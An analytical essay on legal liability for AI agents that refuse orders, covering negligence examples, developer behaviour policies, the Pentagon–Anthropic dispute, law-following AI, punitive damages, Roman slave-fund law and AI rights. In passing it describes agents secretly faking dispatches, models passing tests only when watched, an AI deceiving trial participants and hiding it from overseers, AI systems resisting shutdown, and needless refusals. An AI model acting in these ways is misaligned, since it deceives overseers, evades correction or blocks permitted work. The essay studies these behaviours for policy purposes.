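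If the waterworks ordered disinfectant as needed, the residents' case against the distributor resembles *Moch*. Their better claim is against the waterworks, which should have kept a reserve. But if the distributor had promised to monitor the waterworks' tanks and refill them automatically, and the waterworks had stopped checking them itself, the distributor would look more like the police in *Florence*.

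In that case, much depends on how the agent refuses. If the tank holds enough for three days and the agent immediately tells both companies it will not send more, the waterworks has time to buy elsewhere. But if the agent records its refusal in a log that nobody reads until the tank is empty, the waterworks runs out while still expecting a delivery. An owner that lets its agent refuse must therefore make sure someone receives the refusals.

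An agent that stops halfway through a task is harder to compare with a bystander, because it may have created the danger itself. If it opens a valve to fill a tank and then refuses to close it, a court would probably treat the episode as careless conduct.

The residents could also sue the developer for a design defect. A smoke alarm that stays silent in a fire can be defective even though it did not start the fire, because its purpose is to protect people. That argument is stronger for an agent sold for emergency supply than for a general ordering agent whose developer never knew that anyone's health depended on it.

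### When the manager ships the load anyway

Now suppose the agent correctly refuses to dispatch an unchecked load. The manager books a lorry by hand, the load leaks, and the driver breathes in the fumes. The distributor is liable for the manager's carelessness in the usual way. The developer has a strong defence, because its agent refused to make the dispatch that caused the injury.

The driver's lawyer will ask for the agent's log. Under the hearsay rule, American courts often exclude a statement made outside court when it is offered to prove that it is true, but the rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker placed automatically by software was not hearsay. The driver can also use the log for a different purpose, to show that the manager was warned.

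The Hand formula shows how much that warning matters. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, the agent refused 9 harmful orders and about 20 harmless ones, so about 31% of the refused orders were harmful. Since a harmful order causes expected harm of $200,000, shipping a refused order would cause about $62,000 of expected harm on average. A review by the safety officer costs $1,000, so shipping a refused order without one is clearly negligent. Only one of the 971 accepted orders was harmful. The expected harm was about $200 per accepted order, so the formula would not require the same review for those.

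A refusal from a less accurate agent is a weaker warning. If the agent wrongly refused 30% of the harmless orders, the expected harm from each refused order would fall to about $5,900. The review would still be worth its cost, but a jury might have some sympathy for a manager who had seen about 300 false alarms that year.

A recorded refusal can also increase the damages. Courts may award punitive damages against a company that knew of a serious danger and ignored it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), jurors heard that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the Pinto's fuel system, and a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. A log entry identifying the two reacting chemicals, followed four minutes later by the manager's manual booking, would be similar evidence. It could also help a prosecutor prove that the manager was reckless.

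The distributor cannot safely delete the log once it expects a lawsuit, because a court may punish it for destroying evidence. It could choose an agent that never refuses, which would avoid creating some embarrassing evidence but lead to more leaks. A distributor that switched agents just after a correct refusal would also have to explain why. Like an approval log, a record of refusals helps a distributor that acted on the refusals.

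### Who decides what an agent refuses?

The distributor can write some refusals into its agent's instructions, but developers set most of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. In this respect, developers are among the "shadow principals" Lee describes, because the manager may learn of their rules only when the agent refuses an instruction.

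Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), compares Claude to a conscientious objector. Claude may decline a task it considers seriously wrong, even if the task comes from Anthropic. It should be open about declining, though it need not always give its reasons, and it should not deliberately do poor work while pretending to do its best.

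The constitution is much stricter about acting against the people in charge. Claude may object, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. For now, it should also basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Askell and colleagues accept that a good human professional might sometimes make such a report. But they doubt Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and they point out that society has no arrangements for AI whistleblowers.

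Under the chain of command described in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company's models should follow its published rules, called the Model Spec, and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, its business customers and users. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. OpenAI intended an earlier revision of the Spec to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. Under the Spec, models should also not evade shutdown or appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

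Both companies would therefore accept an agent that tells the manager it will not dispatch a dangerous load, but neither would want it to cancel the order and accuse the distributor in a letter to the customer. They differ more over instructions that are lawful but harmful. Both documents combine rules with judgement, but Anthropic leaves more to the model's ethical judgement, so the model may notice a danger that no rule covers. OpenAI relies more on written rules and ranks of authority, so a customer may find it easier to predict what the agent will refuse.

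Anthropic's approach also departs from the duty of a human legal agent, who must either follow a lawful instruction she thinks is wrong or resign. A customer that dislikes this approach can buy another model or try to negotiate.

These documents describe what the companies want, and their models do not always comply. Jurors may still consider a company's own rules when deciding what reasonable care requires, though the rules do not settle the question. If an agent pretended to run the hazard check, the driver's lawyer could cite the documents to show that the developer itself considered such behaviour unacceptable.

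### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department rejected Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, which the department's agencies had used since 2024. In autumn 2025, it had told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

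Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold "any veto power" over it. When Anthropic refused to give in, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The dispute was over a contract, and Claude had not refused a military order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on the Department and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The government did point to one case in which Claude refused instructions. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the system for the agency's work.

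Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Department could choose its own suppliers. In an earlier ruling, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she had written that the Department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command.

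In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority thought the Department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that Claude would not perform functions the Department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

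An unexpected shutdown in the middle of an operation would be dangerous, but the two limits Anthropic insisted on were in a contract the Department could read in advance. The majority's argument depends on what Anthropic might do to the model later. Judge Lin saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage it, while the appeals court was more willing to defer to the Secretary's judgement.

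On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Department has not waited for the outcome to move its classified work to other systems. In September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it was about to finish the move.

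So far, the developer has borne much of the cost. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Department has less to fear from an obedient system than a private company would. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, points out that immunity rules often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits over unlawful acts. In terms of the earlier calculation, the Department pays for a small share of the harm, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to accept a supplier's limits. Other developers that want the Department's contracts now have a commercial reason to set fewer limits.

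## Could liability rules reward a principled refusal?

A liability rule cannot reward an AI agent, because the agent owns nothing and gains nothing when its owner wins a lawsuit. It can only reward the people who decide what the agent will refuse: the developer that trains it, the business that buys it and the staff who configure it. If the chemical distributor would owe $1 million more for shipping a load that its ordering agent had declined to book, it has a reason to buy an agent that declines such loads, and the developer has a reason to sell one.

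### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They have in mind agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such agents could competently commit fraud or extortion, so O'Keefe and colleagues want them to refuse illegal orders and not to break the law on their own initiative to please their principals.

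The alternative they fear is the "AI henchman", an agent that is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever its principal would gain more from the offence than it would lose by getting caught. Otherwise it obeys, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. The henchman resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only in order to predict what will happen to him. A law-following agent would behave like the people described by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who accept a rule as a guide to their conduct whether or not anyone would punish them for breaking it.

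A henchman could also be better at crime than a human accomplice. Prosecutors can't offer it a plea bargain, its owner may be able to erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes even from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect henchmen to find buyers, because every legal limit on an agent has some disadvantage for its user. The distributor's figures support this, since the distributor prefers the obedient agent whenever it pays for less than 72% of the harm.

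The proposal would place legal duties on the agent itself, making it a "legal actor" with duties but not necessarily any rights. In reply to the objection that an agent is only a tool, the proposal gives the example of a knife that could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade. The law could reasonably require that knife to do so, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing. People would remain responsible, because developers and principals would have to make sure that their agents followed the law.

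The law already treats two other artificial actors, corporations and governments, this way. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that keep breaking the law. Directors breach their duty of good faith if they deliberately make a company break the law, and they must also watch for lawbreaking by others in the company. Governments have separated powers, a president with a duty to execute the laws faithfully, and soldiers who must disobey some orders. An aspiring dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse, and a government staffed by AI henchmen would lose that safeguard.

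### Why not wait for the lawsuit?

O'Keefe and colleagues support liability after the event but think it is too weak on its own. Illegal acts by a capable agent may be hard to detect, victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and companies can arrange to have too little money to pay damages. Government immunity makes these problems worse.

Their example is a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. He is rude to a guard, so the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The state is immune, but he can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay on her behalf. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. He cannot sue the agent, because it is not a person, or the medical staff, because the agent deceived them, and the state is still immune.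 He might sue the official who put the software in charge, but he would have to show that the official was deliberately indifferent to his health, which is much harder than proving a forgery.

The paper therefore proposes that agents pass a test of whether they follow the law before they do government work where lawbreaking could cause serious damage. Congress could also void official acts by untested agents. The paper is more tentative about private businesses, because requiring approval for every agent could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. It suggests that developers might at least have to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow.

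### Vague laws, unjust laws and mistakes

An agent can follow the law only if it can work out what the law requires, which is harder for a vague standard such as "reasonable care" than for a speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to an authority people already accept, but many rules that bind the government never come before a court. The prediction would also have to ignore some facts, such as whether the judge takes bribes, because they don't affect whether an act is legal. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents run some legal risk, as people do, and consult lawyers in hard cases. They add that the law, unlike ethics, has an accepted way of settling disputes.

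Unjust laws are a harder problem. In a dictatorship, law-following agents might report dissidents or block acts of resistance, and the paper admits that its proposal could then promote "rule by law". It leaves the question open, but replies in part that agents need not obey every law, that the law need not be the only limit on what agents do, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. This reply helps in a country whose most important laws are decent, but much less in one that uses criminal law as the means of repression.

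Agents will also make legal mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a set of tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly about 82% of the time, while models recalled the right rule only about 59% of the time. Later models are far better, as O'Keefe and colleagues expected, but many agents could still make the same mistake at once. If one judge misread a statute, every law-following agent in the country might change its behaviour that day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges randomly chosen from around the country.

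Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of the proposal workable but doubts the engineering. An agent may learn to obey the law only while someone is testing it, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Experiments have already shown that some models recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to pass it.

It also matters whether an agent follows the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that follows the letter will look for whatever the wording does not forbid. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system given all the world's financial information and laws, and told to maximize legal profit, would find loopholes that people might never notice. Penalties cannot prevent this, because exploiting a loophole is legal. An agent that follows the spirit has to judge what a law is for, and Hernandez Delgado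 points out that this reopens the arguments about values that the law was supposed to settle.

Hernandez Delgado warns that without ways to catch such behaviour, the framework could reward "the simulation, rather than the substance, of lawful behaviour". The same could happen under any liability rule that rewards companies for refusals.

### Five possible rules

| Rule | Whose incentive changes | Has anyone proposed it? |
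|---|---|---|
| An agent that fails to refuse is defective | The developer's | Yes, in a model bill and in lawsuits |
| Lower damages for owners who respect refusals | The owner's | Hypothetical |
| Higher damages for owners who push past a refusal | The owner's | Hypothetical, though punitive damages can already work this way |
| Protection for developers sued over refusals in good faith | The developer's | Hypothetical |
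| Punitive damages for risks too large to compensate | The developer's and the owner's | Yes, by Gabriel Weil |

The discussion of the three hypothetical rules is analysis, not an account of anyone's proposal.

#### Treating a missing refusal as a defect

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures, written by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Under the bill, a court deciding whether a powerful AI model was defective would have to consider whether its "refusal behaviors" and other safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. It would also have to consider whether a person could understand, direct and countermand the model in time to prevent the harm. The two tests are compatible, because the second requires only enough control to prevent harm.

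Families are already making a similar argument in court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI originally programmed ChatGPT to refuse questions about self-harm outright, told it in May 2024 to stay in such conversations, and removed the subject from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a case over the death of another user, Zane Shamblin, the plaintiffs name true refusal, or ending the conversation, as a feasible safer design, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reported in June that a San Francisco court had brought a dozen such cases together.

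O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version based on negligence, in which developing, deploying or using an AI henchman could itself be a failure to take reasonable care. That would give owners a reason to want refusals too.

A rule that rewards refusal could fail because refusing is sometimes the wrong response. A chatbot may turn away someone in distress who has nobody else to talk to. A jury sees the conversation that ended in a death but not the ones that helped, so it may overrate refusal as a way to prevent harm.

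The rule could also discourage developers from adopting strict refusals. A developer that adopts them and later relaxes them leaves a record that plaintiffs can quote, a risk it could avoid by never adopting them. Courts could reduce this problem by comparing each model with the safest practical design, regardless of the developer's past policies.

#### Lower damages for owners who respect refusals

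Suppose courts reduced the damages owed by any owner that had respected its agent's refusals. The reduction would apply only when the agent caused harm by following an order it should have refused. A good agent would rarely do that, so its owner would rarely benefit.

In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, a distributor that pays for 60% of the harm is $216,000 worse off with the refusing agent than with the obedient one. The refusing agent catches nine of the ten harmful orders. Even if the court excused the distributor from all liability for the tenth, the distributor would save only $120,000, so it would still choose the obedient agent.

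The distributor would gain more from a worse agent. Suppose the agent caught only five of the ten harmful orders and wrongly refused just as many harmless ones. The distributor would keep its profit on the other five, pay nothing for the $1 million of expected harm they caused, and end up $304,000 better off than with the obedient agent. The rule would therefore reward distributors for using agents that miss many dangerous orders, at the victims' expense.

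A safer version would reduce only punitive damages, so victims would still get full compensation. Missouri's failed bill would have done the same for companies that followed risk standards. The owner should also have to show that its agent's refusals had proved reliable in tests.

#### Higher damages for owners who push past a refusal

Now suppose an owner must pay double if it carries out an order that its agent openly refused, without review by a qualified person, and the order causes harm. In the same example, the average refused order would earn the distributor about $45,000 and cause about $62,000 of expected harm. Under ordinary damages, a distributor that pays for 40% of the harm would expect to pay about $25,000, so it would gain about $20,000 by carrying out the order. It would earn less, about $13,000 on average, by sending the order to the safety officer, who releases only harmless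 orders.

With double damages, the distributor would expect to pay about $50,000 for pushing an order through and would lose about $5,000 overall, so it would use the safety officer instead. Doubling the award works if the distributor would otherwise pay for only a small share of the harm because victims fail to trace the damage or lose their lawsuits. It has no effect on a distributor that could not pay the original award.

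Some plaintiffs and legislators want punitive damages against developers that weaken safeguards. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raine family, told TIME that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision". The family's lawyers will have to prove that the company knew of the risks and disregarded them. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* describes a Michigan bill that would let minors seek punitive damages over chatbots that can encourage illegal activities, or that override required safety guardrails in pursuit of users' engagement. An owner that overrides an agent's refusal has also ignored a safeguard, but it may have had a good reason.

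The exception for orders that a qualified person has reviewed is therefore essential. Without it, owners would be afraid to overrule even an agent that was plainly wrong.

#### Protecting developers from lawsuits over refusals

A developer might build a more cautious agent if customers could not sue the developer over the agent's good-faith refusals. American law has a precedent in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that act in good faith to restrict access to material they consider objectionable.

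Under existing proposals to protect AI developers from liability, a developer could qualify even if its agent refused nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation discusses immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose how they work. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would limit lawsuits over catastrophic harm against developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026).

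A rule protecting refusals would probably change little for the distributor's developer, whose contract already excludes most claims for lost sales. It would matter more to people who fall ill because an agent sold for emergency supply refused a delivery, since they could lose a good claim against the developer. It would also give the developer less reason to correct needless refusals.

Courts would have trouble deciding what counts as good faith. A developer could train its agent not to help customers build competing products and call the restriction a safety measure. A court would have to examine, for example, whether the developer had published the restriction in advance and measured how often the agent applied it wrongly. Limiting the protection to claims for lost profits would avoid most of the harm to victims, but would give developers little new reason to build cautious agents.

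#### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer that caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

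Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Without the punitive damages, the companies responsible would pay $10 million, about 0.5% of the $2.01 billion in actual and expected harm they created.

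Not every accident says equally much about the risk of catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore gives a formula for each victim's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion.
- CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the defendant could pay for. Here, CP ÷ CT is 1/100.
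- EP measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the harm that the defendant could pay for.

If a participant's injury is tied to the catastrophe as closely as the average, she gets $20 million. If it is tied half as closely, she gets $10 million.

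These damages would reward a developer for building a system that openly told its overseers it could not find enough willing participants, because doing so would have prevented the injuries and therefore the whole award. A much smaller increase in damages could change an ordinary owner's choice. If the distributor pays for 60% of the harm, raising every award by just over a fifth would push its share above the break-even point of 72%, provided it had the money to pay.

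Since many companies would not have the money, Weil also wants compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its system unless it found affordable insurance or had enough capital to cover the risk itself. He has kept to this plan. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which he would argue for strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages together.

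American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is hard to prove in most cases of AI harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. A state could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not change the constitutional limit.

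The award also depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the jury put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, each participant would receive $2 million instead of $20 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury that has seen how a system failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. He suggests testing whether a model can cause a particular catastrophe and, if so, how likely it is to do so.

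Weil's plan works badly if a catastrophe is likely to come without any smaller accident first. He also concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might work hard to eliminate the smaller accidents while doing little about the catastrophe. For example, a developer could train its system out of the clumsy deceptions that patients notice but leave it prone to deceive when the stakes are higher. Weil responds by putting heavy weight on how closely each accident is tied to the larger risk, but this is one of the hardest figures in the formula to estimate.

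### Who would set the principles?

If an agent's refusals affect who is liable, whoever decides when it refuses gains power over what other people may do. In practice, that is mostly the developer. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that a developer that imposes its own definition of harmlessness on an agent can interfere with the agent's loyalty to its user.

Some liability proposals would increase this power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, would make developers of the most capable models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. Independent deployers would owe nothing under the bill. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to build in refusals that their customers could not remove, while those customers would have no reason under the bill to object to an overly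 obedient agent.

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather take the principles from the law than from developers. They recall that in early 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and refused to draw a white couple, though it drew couples of other races. Critics concluded that this behavior reflected the politics of Google's staff. The law has its own biases, but elected legislators write it, independent judges interpret it, and citizens can campaign to change it.

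A liability rule could follow this approach by rewarding only refusals of illegal orders. The distributor would owe more damages if it overruled an agent that refused to load cyanide with acid, but not if it overruled one that refused to sell a legal pesticide because the developer disapproved of pesticides. This rule would not cover orders that are lawful but dangerous, such as an order to ship an unchecked load that breaks no transport rule. A legislature could extend it to orders that create a serious risk of death or injury to others. Developers could still restrict other uses by contract, but their customers would not owe extra damages for ignoring those restrictions.

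### Too many refusals, or none at all

Rewarding refusal could lead agents to refuse too much, because neither the owner nor the developer bears the full loss to a customer who needed the goods. Courts should therefore consider how often an agent refuses harmless orders as well as how often it accepts dangerous ones, so that an agent that refuses everything isn't judged a safe design.

Owners could instead switch off the refusals or the logs, so that there is no recorded refusal for them to override. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep, for at least six years, logs and records of who had the power to override or shut down a model. If the records were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. A legislature could apply the same rule to owners, and treat an owner that had switched off a refusal like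 one that had ignored it.

An owner could still buy an agent that has no refusals to switch off, and higher damages for ignoring a refusal would give owners a further reason to do so. Treating the missing refusal as a defect would help, because the developer would then have to pay damages for selling the agent, and could charge more for it or stop selling it.

### Rewarding open refusal without rewarding secret resistance

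An agent that openly refuses leaves evidence that people can check: a dated message to the manager, an undispatched order, and a decision that a person then made. Secret resistance leaves a false record, such as a report of a dispatch that never happened or a wrong address entered to send the lorry astray.

A rule could therefore credit a refusal only if the agent promptly reported it to someone with the authority to decide and did nothing else to block the order. If the agent faked the dispatch, neither its owner nor its developer would get credit, even if the load was dangerous. Courts could also treat the faked dispatch as a sign of a defect. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, it matters whether the people running a model had enough information to identify risks and could intervene in time, and a manager who believes a lorry has left has no reason to intervene.

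The rule would be fair to owners only if they could still overrule the agent after a proper review. Otherwise, an open refusal would effectively bind the owner, who would lose the control that the rule was supposed to preserve.

Faked work is still hard to detect, and an agent that refuses openly during tests may resist secretly at work. If only one faked dispatch in ten is discovered, the developer can expect to pay, on average, a tenth of the penalty for each one. The distributor can improve the odds of detection by comparing its agent's log with records the agent cannot alter, such as the haulage firm's list of collections.

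## Could an AI agent bear the liability itself?

The chemical distributor pays for its ordering agent's mistakes because the agent is property and has no money. A legislature could change both facts. If the agent had its own fund, the injured lorry driver could collect from that, and the distributor would have less reason to supervise the agent. But someone would have to put money into the fund, and that person or company might then want to control the agent. Roman law had a similar arrangement for enslaved people.

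### The Roman fund

Roman slaves ran shops, ships and workshops for their masters. A slave was not a legal person, so a merchant who sold him goods on credit could not sue him. At first the merchant could not sue the master either, because a contract bound only the people who made it. Heine and Quintavalla explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that merchants became reluctant to deal with slaves, and that Roman magistrates gradually gave merchants six ways to sue the master. Three made him liable for the whole debt, and three for only part of it.

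The best-known limited remedy concerned the *peculium*, a fund that a master set aside for a slave to manage. It legally belonged to the master and could include money, land and even other slaves. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci's *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* describes such businesses as an indirect way for masters to limit their liability.

Suppose a slave buys wine on credit for 100 aurei (gold coins), the wine turns to vinegar, and the seller demands payment. The slave has 60 aurei in his fund and owes his master 20.

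| How the slave came to buy the wine | Master owes the seller | Seller loses |
|---|---|---|
| His master ordered the purchase | 100 | 0 |
| His master had put him in charge of a wine shop, and he bought stock for it | 100 | 0 |
| He was trading on his own initiative with the fund | 40 | 60 |

In the last case, the master could subtract what the slave owed him before paying anyone else. According to *The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932), a translation of the emperor Justinian's collection of legal writings, the master could also enlarge the fund or take it away, but he was liable if he drained it by fraud. He had to repay in full whatever the slave had spent on the master's behalf. *Book IV* of Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook from the year 533, gives the example of a slave who borrows ten aurei and uses five to pay his master's creditor. The master owes the lender those five regardless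 of how much is in the fund, but owes the other five only to the extent that the fund can cover them.

These rules covered contracts. If a slave stole or damaged property, the master could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim, so he never had to lose more than the slave was worth. The same rule would be useless to the lorry driver, because the distributor could hand him a copy of the ordering agent, which he has no use for, and keep using its own.

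The ordering agent is more like the slave in charge of the wine shop than the slave with a peculium, the example writers on AI usually cite. The distributor appointed it to take orders, so a Roman master in the distributor's position would have owed the customers the full amount. Heine and Quintavalla similarly conclude that an AI system's owner could be liable for the tasks the system is supposed to perform in the owner's business.

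The comparison is morally charged because the institution was slavery. Masters owned human beings and could sell them, beat them and take back a peculium that a slave had spent years building up. Some slaves bought their freedom with the money, but the six remedies existed to protect merchants and masters. Discussing the peculium only as business law leaves out most of what it was. Heine and Quintavalla stress that they do not offer Roman law as a blueprint and that slaves could think and feel. If future AI systems could suffer, the comparison would be even more troubling, because lawmakers would be copying a system of exploitation.

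### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. It also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for makers, owners and users who contributed to the fund. People would therefore have supplied the money even when the robot was the defendant. A penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour, because no robot at the time was motivated to protect its fund.

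More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. They argued that it overestimated what even the best robots could do, and that companies did not set a precedent for it, because people direct companies. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor who led the effort, warned that the new status would erase manufacturers' responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had similarly argued in 2017 that a maker could use a robot with an almost empty fund to shield itself from victims' claims.

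Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, also called electronic personhood premature. The paper took up the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo's suggestion of a "digital peculium", which would give a robot a fund without making it a person. The Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the EU later extended product liability to software makers instead.

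The complaint that the machines are too simple has become much less convincing, since AI agents now do work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The worry about empty funds still holds, and it applies just as much to a digital peculium unless the law sets a minimum amount or requires insurance.

### An agent with its own money

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that AI systems at least as capable as people should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. The proposal's main purpose is to prevent violent conflict between people and AI, rather than to compensate accident victims.

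Under current law, a company may switch off or retrain an AI system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If both leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Legal duties backed by penalties would not help much, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

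Trade gives an AI system something to lose. It might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can repeat it indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained from a surprise attack. Courts can enforce these small bargains, but a promise not to attack would be worthless because an attack might leave no court to enforce it.

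The model assumes that both sides value a distant gain as much as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this holds only for patient traders. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of them is worth

3 ÷ (1 − d)

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one exchange a week, a side that discounts the future by a little over 3% a year would do better to attack. With one exchange a day, it could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace. The argument is therefore much stronger for systems that trade frequently.

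In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Salib called the model very simple and suggested placing much of the liability on the AI system itself. He reasoned that a developer that has to let its system run its own affairs can no longer do much to prevent accidents, so making the developer pay for all of them would achieve little. The developer could still be liable for careless training.

The system would pay damages out of its earnings, but a new system has none. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that it might have to buy insurance from its developer. Salib replied that a developer who was the only seller could charge a monopoly price. He also said, with some hesitation, that the law need not let an AI system escape its debts through bankruptcy. If the system owed the driver $1 million and could spare $100,000 a year, it would pay him in full over ten years, provided it stayed in business.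 Ten years is a long time to wait for someone who cannot work, so insurance seems better.

One objection is that wealth could make a dangerous system more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would let a system keep its rights only if it did not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They concede that trade would not restrain a system powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself.

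### A company run by software

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a more conventional arrangement, the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents manage. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate, which the AI manager could share with other agents for limited purposes.

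The certificate addresses the problem of identifying which copy of an AI agent to punish. An ordering agent might create a dozen copies of itself to check one load, then delete them, and a court that fined the wrong copy would deter nothing. An A-corp would continue to exist as copies were created and deleted, and its human owners would be on record.

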